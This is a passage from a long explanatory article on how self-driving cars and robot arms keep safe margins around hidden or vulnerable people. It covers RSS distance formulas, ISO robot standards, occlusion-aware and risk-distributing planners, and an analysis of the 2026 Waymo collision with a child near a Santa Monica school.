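$v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ throughout that time and then brakes at only $a_{\text{brake}}$, the minimum that RSS requires, while the front car brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking that the rear car must allow for. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance derived above.

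Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 5 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The minimum safe distance is then 19.3 metres. When the gap falls below that, the rear car has 0.5 seconds to react and must then brake at 5 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the same result by machine, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel.

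The proof assumes a limit on how hard the front car can brake. If that car brakes at 9 m/s², the 19.3-metre distance can be about 1.6 metres too short. Designers could remove the problem by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but the minimum distance would then be 33.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this assumption would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

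### What RSS assumes about hidden people

RSS requires the car to act as if any hidden position could contain a road user moving at any speed, except where that would create what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an unreasonable situation. They define two kinds of unreasonable situation.

Suppose a building blocks the view along a main road that a car needs to join. However carefully the car edges forward, a hidden vehicle could always be coming fast enough to hit it, so the car could never join unless it assumed a limit on hidden vehicles' speed. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore assumes that hidden road users travel within a range of plausible speeds, which may depend on the location and on who has priority. A car that others cannot see must also keep its own speed reasonable.

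The other involves improper behaviour by someone else. A car following another at 30 m/s (67 mph) cannot see whether a stationary vehicle is hidden just beyond the car in front. To stop in time if there is one, the follower would need a gap of 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds, even if it braked at 10 m/s², and drivers commonly leave less. Under RSS, the follower may assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, the follower may crash without having broken any rule.

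The paper treats a child behind a parked car like hidden traffic, and allows the driverless car to assume that a hidden pedestrian will not jump into its path. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a web page on the RSS rules, sounds more cautious. It says that people drive extra carefully in a crowded school drop-off zone because children are unpredictable, and that driverless cars will have to make similar assumptions. The two are compatible only if someone sets a higher plausible speed for hidden pedestrians near schools, a parameter that RSS includes but gives no value for.

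The margin for a pedestrian in view also depends on the chosen settings. With a half-second delay and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the margin is 50 centimetres for someone standing on a residential road. For someone running at 10 km/h, the paper gives about 15 metres with the same settings, but the stopping formula gives closer to 5 metres.

RSS is a standard of responsibility, and a car can meet it and still hit someone. For example, a car complies even if it hits a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) places the choice of such standards outside engineering. It describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as fundamentally social, because the line depends on what a particular society accepts.

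### The distance between a person and a robot arm

Industrial robots use a similar formula with fewer assumptions about good behaviour. Where there is no fence, a monitoring system slows or stops the arm before a person gets closer than the protective separation distance. The International Organization for Standardization set out the calculation in its 2016 specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066:

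$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the arm has stopped.
- $S_r$ and $S_s$ are how far the arm moves while the system reacts and while the arm brakes.
- $C$ is how far part of the body can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The current edition of the main standard for robot applications, ISO 10218-2:2025, incorporates the specification's material on collaborative work.

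Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and it travels 15 centimetres while stopping. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 64 centimetres and the arm covers 25. Adding 20 centimetres for reach, 10 for error in the person's position and 1 for error in the robot's gives a separation distance of 1.2 metres.

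This calculation assumes that the person keeps walking towards the arm until it has stopped, so it doesn't rely on them noticing it. The RSS distance has no terms for position error, and RSS handles sensing mistakes in a separate part of its model. A car that keeps the minimum RSS distance but overestimates the gap by a metre is therefore a metre too close. Larger margins are also easier to accept in a factory than on a street, because a stopped arm doesn't hold up traffic.

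### Everywhere a hidden person could be

The strictest way to handle hidden people is to suppose that every hidden spot contains someone who may move in any direction at top speed. Their reachable set is every place they could be after a given time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, write the requirement as

$$\mathcal{O} \oplus \mathcal{B}(\bar v s + r) \subseteq \mathcal{H}(s).$$

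$\mathcal{O}$ is the area hidden now, and $\bar v$ is the highest speed of anyone in it. The symbols $\oplus\,\mathcal{B}(\cdot)$ mean that the area grows outwards by the distance in the brackets, which includes a margin $r$ for body size and sensing error. The robot must treat all of $\mathcal{H}(s)$ as occupied $s$ seconds from now. If hidden people move at up to 1 m/s and the margin is 0.6 metres, each hidden area grows outwards by 2.6 metres over 2 seconds.

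Kim and colleagues use these areas in a filter that can adjust the commands of any planner. It changes each command as little as possible while keeping a backup manoeuvre available. The backup must stay outside every growing area and end somewhere the robot can remain safe.

In simulation, the robot crossed a 30-metre square in which up to 50 moving obstacles kept hiding one another. It moved at up to 1 m/s and could sense obstacles up to 10 metres away. In the most crowded settings, the filter completed 86% of 100 runs with a model that steers like a wheeled robot and 70% with one that has limited braking. It did better at every density than the five methods Kim and colleagues compared it with. Each update took the filter less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 69 to 187 milliseconds for OA-MPC, a planner that includes reachable sets in its route calculation. OA-MPC's designers built it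 for stationary obstructions, so the comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

Between 14% and 30% of those crowded runs failed, even though the filter has a proof of safety. The proof applies only if the robot still has a valid backup after each new observation, and a moving obstacle can create a new hidden area nearby at any time. The software also checks the backup only at sampled moments. In a small hardware demonstration, a wheeled robot approached a blind crossing while another came from behind a wall. With a filter that considered only visible obstacles, the first robot reacted too late and collided. With the new filter, it steered away from the wall before the other robot appeared, and it reached its goal.

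Designers often shrink reachable sets by leaving out some behaviour. Althoff and colleagues exclude any movement that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). Nyberg and colleagues likewise guarantee safety only for hidden road users who follow the rules. Neither guarantee may cover a child who dashes out between parked cars.

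### What an empty view rules out

A planner that uses past observations can shrink the reachable set without excluding any behaviour. To update the hidden set, Nyberg and colleagues work out every state that any road user could have reached since the last observation, then remove the states within the current view, because the sensors would have detected anyone there. The same update adds someone who was in view and has since walked behind a van.

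Suppose the car sees that a 6-metre driveway is empty just before a parked van blocks the view. One second later, a person walking in from the far end at 2 m/s could have covered only 2 metres, so the 4 metres nearest the road are still empty. After 3 seconds a person could be anywhere in the driveway, so the earlier view no longer helps.

Seeing nobody come out is also evidence about how people behind an obstacle are moving. If the car watches the opening between two parked cars for 1 second and nobody appears, the planner can rule out a child who was running towards the road at 3 m/s from within 3 metres. A child could still be standing motionless behind the bumper, however long the car waits.

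A limit on acceleration still helps with the standing child. A child who starts from rest 1 metre back and accelerates at 2 m/s² takes 1 second to reach the opening. To use this limit, the planner has to track possible speeds as well as positions. Nyberg did this in earlier work on motorway driving, but the 2026 planner tracks only positions.

### How likely a hidden person is

Another approach is to estimate how likely it is that someone will emerge, and to put a chance constraint on collisions. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, require the probability $\Psi$ of getting through safely to stay at or above $1 - \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the risk that the designer will tolerate. Their controller keeps to this by limiting how fast the probability may fall:

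$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\eta\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big).$$

When the car's safety is well above the target, it is allowed to decline quickly. At the target it must not decline, and below the target it must improve. The constant $\eta$, set at 0.2 in the tests, controls how gradually the limit changes. To find $\Psi$, Wang, Jia and colleagues simulated many approaches from each combination of position and speed and stored the share that ended safely.

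All the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. A parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed the road at 1 m/s at random intervals. Each setting had 50 runs. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the travel time.

| Controller | From 180 m, 10% risk allowed | From 120 m, 5% risk allowed | From 60 m, 10% risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
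| Brake if estimated risk is above zero | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
| Always stop at the crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Reachable sets (OA-MPC) | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| Learned driving model (TransFuser) | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |
| Track a set speed | 100%, 32.7 s | 74%, 9.3 s | 90%, 14.9 s |

The probability limit was the fastest method to meet the target in every setting. This is only limited evidence against worst-case planning, because the controller the paper calls worst-case, in the second row, applies a fixed amount of braking and makes no plan. OA-MPC does plan for the worst case, but it collided partly because its model of the car was inaccurate.

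The allowed risks are also far too high for a real street, since 5% means hitting someone at one in twenty such crossings. Fifty runs are too few to establish much lower rates, because even a single collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The probabilities were unusually accurate because the simulations that produced them used the same pedestrian model as the tests. On a real road, the designer would have to estimate how often and how fast children emerge from behind trucks.

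*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su et al., 2026) describes a method for learning where hidden traffic is dangerous. Real recordings contain few close encounters with hidden vehicles, so a generative model adds vehicles to the hidden parts of recorded scenes and steers them towards conflict with other traffic. A second model learns to predict from the map and the visible area where such conflicts occur. The planner then applies a penalty equal to the predicted risk times the square of the car's speed, so the car slows before it reaches a risky spot.

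They tested this on 100 recorded scenes from a Waymo dataset. The main measure was time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would collide if neither changed speed or direction.

| Planner | Lowest time to collision | Frames with under 3 s to a collision | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 16.29 | 1.38 |
| Predicts paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 14.35 | 1.24 |
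| Reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.64 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded scenes only | 4.91 s | 10.02 | 0.71 |
| Risk map with generated conflicts | 7.72 s | 5.41 | 0.68 |

The generated conflicts account for most of the improvement. The reachable-set planner had less than half the risk score of the full method because, according to Jia and colleagues, it chose lower speeds in risky places. They don't report travel times, so it isn't clear how much any of the planners slowed the car. The tests were also open-loop, meaning the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The tests compare the planned speeds with recorded traffic, but no car drove at those speeds.

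### Keeping a way to stop

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it brings traffic to a halt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a driver who can never join the main road. In the CARLA tests, the controller that braked whenever there was any risk took up to twice as long as the one with a probability limit.

Contingency planning offers a partial answer. The car can follow an efficient plan for the future it expects, without acting as if the worst case is happening, as long as it can still respond safely to the worst case until the view clears.

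Nyberg and colleagues build such a planner from short segments of movement. Each segment must avoid collisions if visible traffic behaves as predicted and nobody emerges from the hidden area. It must also end with the car still able to brake to a stop without hitting anyone in the reachable set. The planner joins segments that meet both conditions into longer plans and chooses the one that scores best. If no plan meets them, the car carries out the emergency stop that it checked in the previous cycle, a fifth of a second earlier.

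The planner also accounts for what the car will be able to see later. When the expected plan brings a stretch of road into view, the car can speed up if the stretch is empty, and it switches to the fallback if someone is there. It doesn't have to choose a single speed now that would suit both cases.

The test was a simulated drive over the crest of a hill. The car wanted to travel at 15 m/s (34 mph) and could brake at 5 m/s². Its view of the road ahead shrank from 50 metres to 15 as it approached the crest. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the stopping formula limits it to about 11 m/s (25 mph) at the top. Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner, with the road beyond the crest either clear or blocked by a stationary vehicle:

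- The version that ignored hidden traffic kept close to its target speed and could not stop in time for the vehicle.
- The version with a separate safety filter drove on normally for 2 seconds, then braked hard whether or not anything was there. It stopped just in time for the vehicle. When the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again.
- The contingency planner slowed down early and smoothly, so the filter never had to step in. It could still stop for the vehicle.

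The filter and the contingency planner used the same worst-case assumptions, so the planner's smoother drive was due entirely to anticipating the worst case. The evidence comes from a simulation of one hill with perfect detection of everything in view, and the model includes no oncoming vehicles.

The reply holds on a hill because the hidden vehicle is ahead and slowing down always leaves room to stop. But on a street of parked cars with only 1 metre to spare, a car moving at any speed above zero has no safe fallback if a child runs out at 3 m/s. A contingency planner that allowed for that child would be as unable to move as any other worst-case planner.

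Whether the car can move depends on the speed assumed for hidden people. OA-MPC in the CARLA tests and Kim and colleagues' filter both set the maximum at 1 m/s, slower than most adults walk. With 1 metre of room, a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², a car can then pass at up to 16 mph. Raising the assumed speed to 1.5 m/s reduces the limit to 5 mph, and at 2 m/s the car cannot pass at all.

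## Extra caution near children and other vulnerable people

Whether a car may pass a row of parked cars can depend on how fast its planner assumes hidden people might move. Near a school, a realistic speed is high because children run. Their unpredictability is one reason for extra caution. The same impact also injures a person on foot far more than a person in a car, and the person on foot gains nothing from the trip.

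Each reason calls for a different change to the planner. If an impact would hurt someone more, the planner should apply a larger penalty, called a severity weight, to hitting them. If someone's movements are harder to predict, the planner should spread probability over more possible futures. If someone gains nothing from the trip, the planner should limit the risk it imposes on them, however much time the passenger would save.

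The reasons for extra caution don't always apply together. A cyclist holding a steady line is predictable but easy to injure, while a lorry drifting between lanes is hard to predict but has a cab that protects its driver. A passenger who asks the car to hurry takes on some risk for their own benefit, but also puts a child on the pavement at risk for that benefit.

### How badly the same impact hurts

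Brian Tefft's 2011 analysis for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimates how a pedestrian's risk rises with the vehicle's speed at impact.

| Chance of the outcome | Severe injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph |
| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph |

The risk of death rises fivefold as impact speed increases from 23 to 42 mph. A penalty equal to the square of the impact speed, like the one in Wongpiromsarn's example, rises only about 3.3-fold, so it understates how much slowing down reduces the risk.

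Tefft used US crashes from 1994 to 1998 and included only pedestrians aged 15 or over. The curve is therefore based on old data and doesn't directly measure the risk to a nine-year-old. Age matters a good deal among the pedestrians it covers. A 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a harm estimate simple enough for a planner to compute while driving. It starts with the change in velocity that a collision causes for road user A:

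$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,u, \qquad u = \sqrt{v_A^2 + v_B^2 - 2v_Av_B\cos\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is speed and $\alpha$ is the angle between the two paths. The closing speed $u$ is how fast the two approach each other, and the fraction divides the shock between them according to mass. An S-shaped curve then converts the velocity change into a harm score between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}.$$

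Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The score is the probability of at least one injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse.

Suppose a 2,200 kg car at 17 mph hits a 30 kg child who is running across its path at 3 m/s. The child's velocity changes by about 8.1 m/s (18 mph) and the car's by 0.1 m/s. The velocity of an 80 kg adult running at the same speed would change by about 7.9 m/s. The formula therefore distinguishes sharply between people and cars but barely between children and adults.

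Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age and all other personal characteristics out of the model, in line with the requirements of ethics committees, so that the car never values one person above another. The drawback is that the model treats the 70-year-old as if she were 30. A designer could avoid both problems by assuming that every pedestrian is as fragile as the frailest person likely to be on that street. The car would then slow down more for everybody and still have no reason to steer towards the sturdier of two people.

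### Contact limits for robot arms

Some factory robots work so close to people that contact is likely sooner or later. For these robots, ISO/TS 15066, the specification that gives the separation distance, also sets maximum contact forces and pressures for different parts of the body. These limits are based largely on the point at which pressure starts to hurt.

If a robot arm presses someone against a fixed surface, the limit is 140 newtons on the chest or hand and 65 newtons on the face. (A newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object.) For a brief knock that leaves the person free to recoil, the specification allows up to twice the limit on most of the body, but no increase for the head or face.

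To turn a force limit $F$ into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a spring:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

The stiffness of the body part is $k$, its effective mass is $m_H$, and the effective mass of the moving robot is $m_R$. For the chest, the specification uses 25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kg. A robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg could then move at up to 0.63 m/s where it might hit someone's chest. It could move at up to about 1.4 m/s where it could reach only their hands, because a hand is light and moves out of the way.

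These limits don't depend on how well the robot predicts the person's movements, which makes them a useful second defence. They assume adult workers, so a robot in a school or a care home would need its own limits. The method is impractical for cars, because the same formula gives a 2,200 kg car a maximum speed of about 0.3 m/s, or 0.6 mph.

### Allowing for people who are hard to predict

If a planner predicts that a person will follow one path, with a bell-shaped spread of error around it, it can allow for unpredictability by widening the spread. The neural network in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner makes this kind of prediction.

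Suppose a boy is standing 2 metres from the edge of the strip of road that a car will occupy. If the standard deviation of his predicted sideways position is half a metre, the chance that he will be in the strip is about 0.003%. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance to 2.3%, which may be enough to make the car slow down.

Widening the spread adds caution for people beside the car's path but can reduce it for people already in the path. If the boy's most likely position is in the middle of the car's 2-metre-wide path, the calculated chance that he is in the path is 95% with a standard deviation of half a metre, but only 38% with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The planner therefore rates the road ahead as safer when the boy's position is less certain.

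A single bell curve is also a poor model of how a child at the kerb will move, because the child will probably either stay put or run. The average of the two is a slow walk into the road, which may be the least likely of the three. Two separate predictions, each with its own probability, describe the child's behaviour better. A planner that uses reachable sets can instead assume a higher maximum speed for the child.

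Using age to predict behaviour is less controversial than using it in a harm score. A planner that predicts from a child's height or gait that she may run gives her more room without placing a value on her life. The car must first recognise that she is a child. In its investigation of the Santa Monica collision, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars "detect and classify children and groups of children", but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

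Engineers can also make the car leave more room without changing the prediction. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles. One recommended leaving extra room wherever something blocks the view. The same specialist thought the car should act early even when it is unsure whether a pedestrian or cyclist is there, and even when that person has no legal right to enter the junction. Another wanted lower speeds throughout pedestrian zones.

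### Risk imposed on people outside the car

A severity weight and a wider prediction both make a collision count for more. But a planner that weighs all harms and delays together can still accept a higher risk to a child if enough passengers urgently need to save time.

Commercial pressure can also put vulnerable people at greater risk. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research which found that passengers have a personal incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs. That gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk from their customers to people outside the car, who have no metal shell to protect them.

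The surest way for a machine to avoid putting someone at risk is to stay away from them. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that school districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides at pickup and drop-off times, after its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. This precaution doesn't rely on the car's predictions, but it denies a ride to everyone who wants one at those times, including parents taking children to school.

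A numerical limit is less drastic. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk and let their planner exceed it only when every available movement would exceed it. In their example, a car stays behind a group of cyclists, however long the delay, because overtaking would exceed the limit and staying behind would not. They compare the limit to existing speed limits and rules on safe distances, which already balance danger against traffic flow without giving a figure for either.

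They suggest the present level of safety with human drivers as a starting point, without proposing a value, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine.

### Sharing out the risk that remains

A planner still has to choose between movements that stay below the limit but expose different people. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner generates many candidate movements. For each one, it calculates the risk to each road user throughout the movement by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm score, and takes the highest value as that person's risk.

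If any candidate passes all the checks, the planner adds up costs for risk, travel time and comfort, and picks the lowest total. If none passes, it ignores time and comfort until an acceptable movement is available again. The risk cost has four parts:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_BJ_B + w_EJ_E + w_MJ_M - w_BJ_R.$$

(The printed equation repeats $J_B$ at the end, but the explanation beside it makes clear that $J_R$ belongs there.)

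- $J_B$ is the average risk over all $n$ road users. Minimising it does the least harm in total.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two road users. It discourages the car from loading the danger onto one person.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power $\gamma \ge 1$. It ignores probability and protects whoever could come off worst.
- $J_R = \sum r_iR_i$ is a discount for responsibility. $R_i$ is the risk to road user $i$, and $r_i$, which is at least 0 and below 1, is that person's share of responsibility for the danger.

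Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist or swing out towards a wall. Passing close gives the cyclist a risk of 8 and the passenger a risk of 1, in some small unit, and swinging out gives each of them a risk of 5. The average risk is 4.5 for the close pass and 5 for the wide one, so a planner that minimised only the average would pass close. But the difference between the two people's risks is 7 for the close pass and zero for the wide one. If the planner instead minimises the sum of the average and the difference, weighted equally, that sum is 11.5 for the close pass and 5 for the wide one, so the car swings out.

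The same arithmetic can lead the planner to choose a movement that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. If the close pass raised the passenger's risk from 1 to 2 and did nothing for the cyclist, the cost would fall from 11.5 to 11. This problem is the basis of what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. With these formulas, it arises for any number of road users whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, unless the other terms outweigh the effect. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their tests, so $w_E$ was above that threshold.

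The greatest-harm term leaves out probability, which the exponent $\gamma$ is meant to correct. Harm lies between 0 and 1, so an exponent of 2 reduces a score of 0.5 to 0.25, but the reduction is the same however likely the collision is.

### Should a planner discount the risk to a rule-breaker?

The responsibility discount is the hardest part of the scheme to reconcile with extra care for children. The planner works out where each road user could legally be at each future moment. If a collision would happen outside that area, the planner treats the person who strayed as responsible and gives less weight to their risk. Geisslinger and colleagues want to reward people who follow the rules, and to deter pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step out. They also assign a small responsibility to every motor vehicle, whatever its behaviour, because the mass and speed of motor vehicles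 create most of the danger in traffic.

Deterrence can't work on a child who doesn't know the rule or forgets it while running. Children's tendency to break traffic rules is one reason to drive slowly near schools, yet the discount gives less weight to the harm that results when they do. A designer could set the discount to zero for children, but the car would then need to consider age, which the planner's design deliberately excludes from its harm estimates.

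The problem also arises with adults. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's objection that moral responsibility can be arbitrarily complex to determine. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing from an attacker, and the car's sensors can't distinguish between the two. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that an algorithm can only use the information available to it. That is true, but it is as much a reason to leave the discount out as to guess who is responsible.

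There may also be an error in the printed formula. Geisslinger and colleagues write that using $w_B$ for both terms ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. The average-risk term divides by the number of road users $n$, however, and the discount does not. The weight on person $i$'s risk in these two terms is therefore

$$w_B\left(\frac{1}{n} - r_i\right).$$

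With four road users and a responsibility of 0.5, this equals $-0.25\,w_B$. A negative weight rewards the planner for putting that person in more danger. Dividing the discount by $n$ as well would fix this.

### What fair planning achieved in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a standard one that ignored risk. They ran each planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others written to be dangerous. Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so they compared the 100 highest risks for each group of people.

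The fair planner exposed other people to considerably less risk than the selfish one did, with about the same risk to its own car. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, and by more than it rose for the car. They still faced more risk than the people in the car, because any collision hurts them more.

In the crashes that actually occurred in the simulations, the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was much less clear, and the fair and selfish planners caused similar harm. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. The result still matters because a planner can lower its own estimates of risk without making anyone safer.

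The simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility discount. The risk estimates included errors in predicting other people's paths but not errors in detecting those people, so a child hidden behind a van had no risk score and was left out of the fair distribution of risk.

### Passing a cyclist

Most decisions about whom to expose to risk arise in everyday situations rather than crashes, and Suryana and colleagues gave their 18 specialists one such case. A passenger in an automated car has an important meeting and will arrive on time if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling half as fast. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now, and no safe place to pass is in sight.

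Only one specialist, the only one with a legal background, thought the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should cross the lines and overtake. They argued that a car close behind makes a cyclist nervous, that drivers stuck behind the car become frustrated, and that a long queue creates other dangers. Suryana and colleagues found that the specialists consistently put safety first and treated traffic law as conditional. But some cited safety as a reason to stay behind and others as a reason to pass, so this ranking didn't settle what the car should do.

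Suppose an autonomous car that normally travels at 30 mph is behind a cyclist travelling at 15 mph. If the car pulls out 10 metres behind the cyclist and returns to its lane 10 metres ahead, it spends about 4 seconds in the opposite lane and covers about 50 metres. An oncoming car at 30 mph would cover the same distance in that time, so the autonomous car must be able to see at least 100 metres of empty road before it pulls out. Overtaking without that view would put the cyclist and anyone in an oncoming car at risk to save the passenger time. Staying behind adds about 2 minutes per mile to the passenger's trip. If the cyclist seems nervous, the car can also drop back to give them more room without entering the opposite lane.

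The interviews are weak evidence of what the specialists think a driverless car should do. Suryana and colleagues asked what the car would do and why, so the specialists volunteered their opinions on what it should do. Some specialists also assumed that the passenger could take the wheel, which isn't possible in a driverless taxi.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica. The most detailed public account is a preliminary one published in March by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator.

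After dropping off a passenger in front of the school on Pearl Street, the empty Waymo car turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph, in daylight and on a dry road. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the stop sign at Pearl Street. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, on the far side from the Waymo car. She went round the front of her vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

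The car braked but hit the girl near its front right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. A Waymo remote assistance worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the regulator's investigation, gives a different path. In that version, the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA wrote it five days after the collision, and the NTSB later drew on video from the car and from a school camera, so the NTSB's version is probably the better one. (The time is uncertain too. The NTSB puts the collision at about 8:30 a.m., whereas the police time in Santa Monica Daily Press'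 *Student Involved in Low-Speed Collision with Waymo Autonomous Vehicle* is about 7:40.)

The difference affects what the car could have expected. A double-parked SUV and a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time both block the view and might hide someone, but the queue probably also contains children who are about to get out.

Police told reporters that the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). A planner with a responsibility discount might therefore have given her risk less weight.

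### Braking quickly and driving slowly

The NTSB's account does not include an impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph. The company also reports that, according to its model of human driving, a fully attentive driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

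The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. A car at a steady 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened at 15 mph.

Braking at a steady rate $a$ over a distance $d$ reduces the square of the speed by $2ad$. By Waymo's figures, its car's braking reduced the square of the speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253, with speeds in mph. Since 15² is 225, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the girl. The modelled human's braking reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 14² = 93. The table applies both reductions to other starting speeds.

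| Speed before braking | Impact speed with Waymo's braking | Impact speed with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

This assumes that the brakes take hold at the same point on the road and slow the car at the same rate, and that the girl is in the same place. The result for 15 mph would hold even if the impact speed had been as high as 8 mph rather than 6. But with braking at 7 m/s², the car would have stopped only about 40 centimetres short of her.

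Changing the assumptions mostly favours the slower car. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the slower car travels 45 centimetres less in that time. It also arrives later. The girl was crossing from the car's left and had almost reached its right side, so a small delay might have let her get clear. But a slower car would have been further back when she appeared, and she might have behaved differently.

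The columns of the table show the effect of quick reaction, and the rows show the effect of prior caution. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's figures imply that the car began braking about 0.3 seconds before the modelled human would have, which reduced the impact speed by 8 mph. But the comparison appears to start both at 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful person would have been driving that fast past that queue. Someone who had slowed to 9 mph would have stopped in time even with the slower reaction.

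The car's speed can be defended. It was 8 mph below the posted limit, and at 25 mph the same braking would have led to an impact at about 19 mph. But the car had recently turned a corner and could still have been accelerating, so the low speed may not have been a precaution. The NTSB doesn't give its speed inside the 15 mph zone. Forty feet past that zone, the limit was higher, but there were still children and a queue, and it was still drop-off time.

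NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" at this earlier stage, given how close it was to the school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. The agency expects to examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits. It will also examine what the car did after the impact. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, all running the same generation of software.

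NHTSA also asked Waymo in writing how it finds and maps school zones, how it determines which speed limit applies, and how many times each vehicle has driven through such a zone. It also requested video of the collision alongside the paths the software had planned for the car and predicted for the people nearby. These could show whether the planner had allowed for a child coming out of the queue before the sensors detected one. The public copy of Waymo's reply, from August 2026, includes the questions but not the answers.

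The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its March account. In November, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but gave no outcome.

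## How people judge and limit risk when they drive

How people judge risk when they drive determines whether a careful driver would have passed the queue in Santa Monica at 17 mph. Psychologists have proposed competing theories of this judgment since 1938. Engineers have turned some of these theories into equations that a planner could use, partly because they hope people will trust a car more if it slows down where they would.

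### What drivers keep in check

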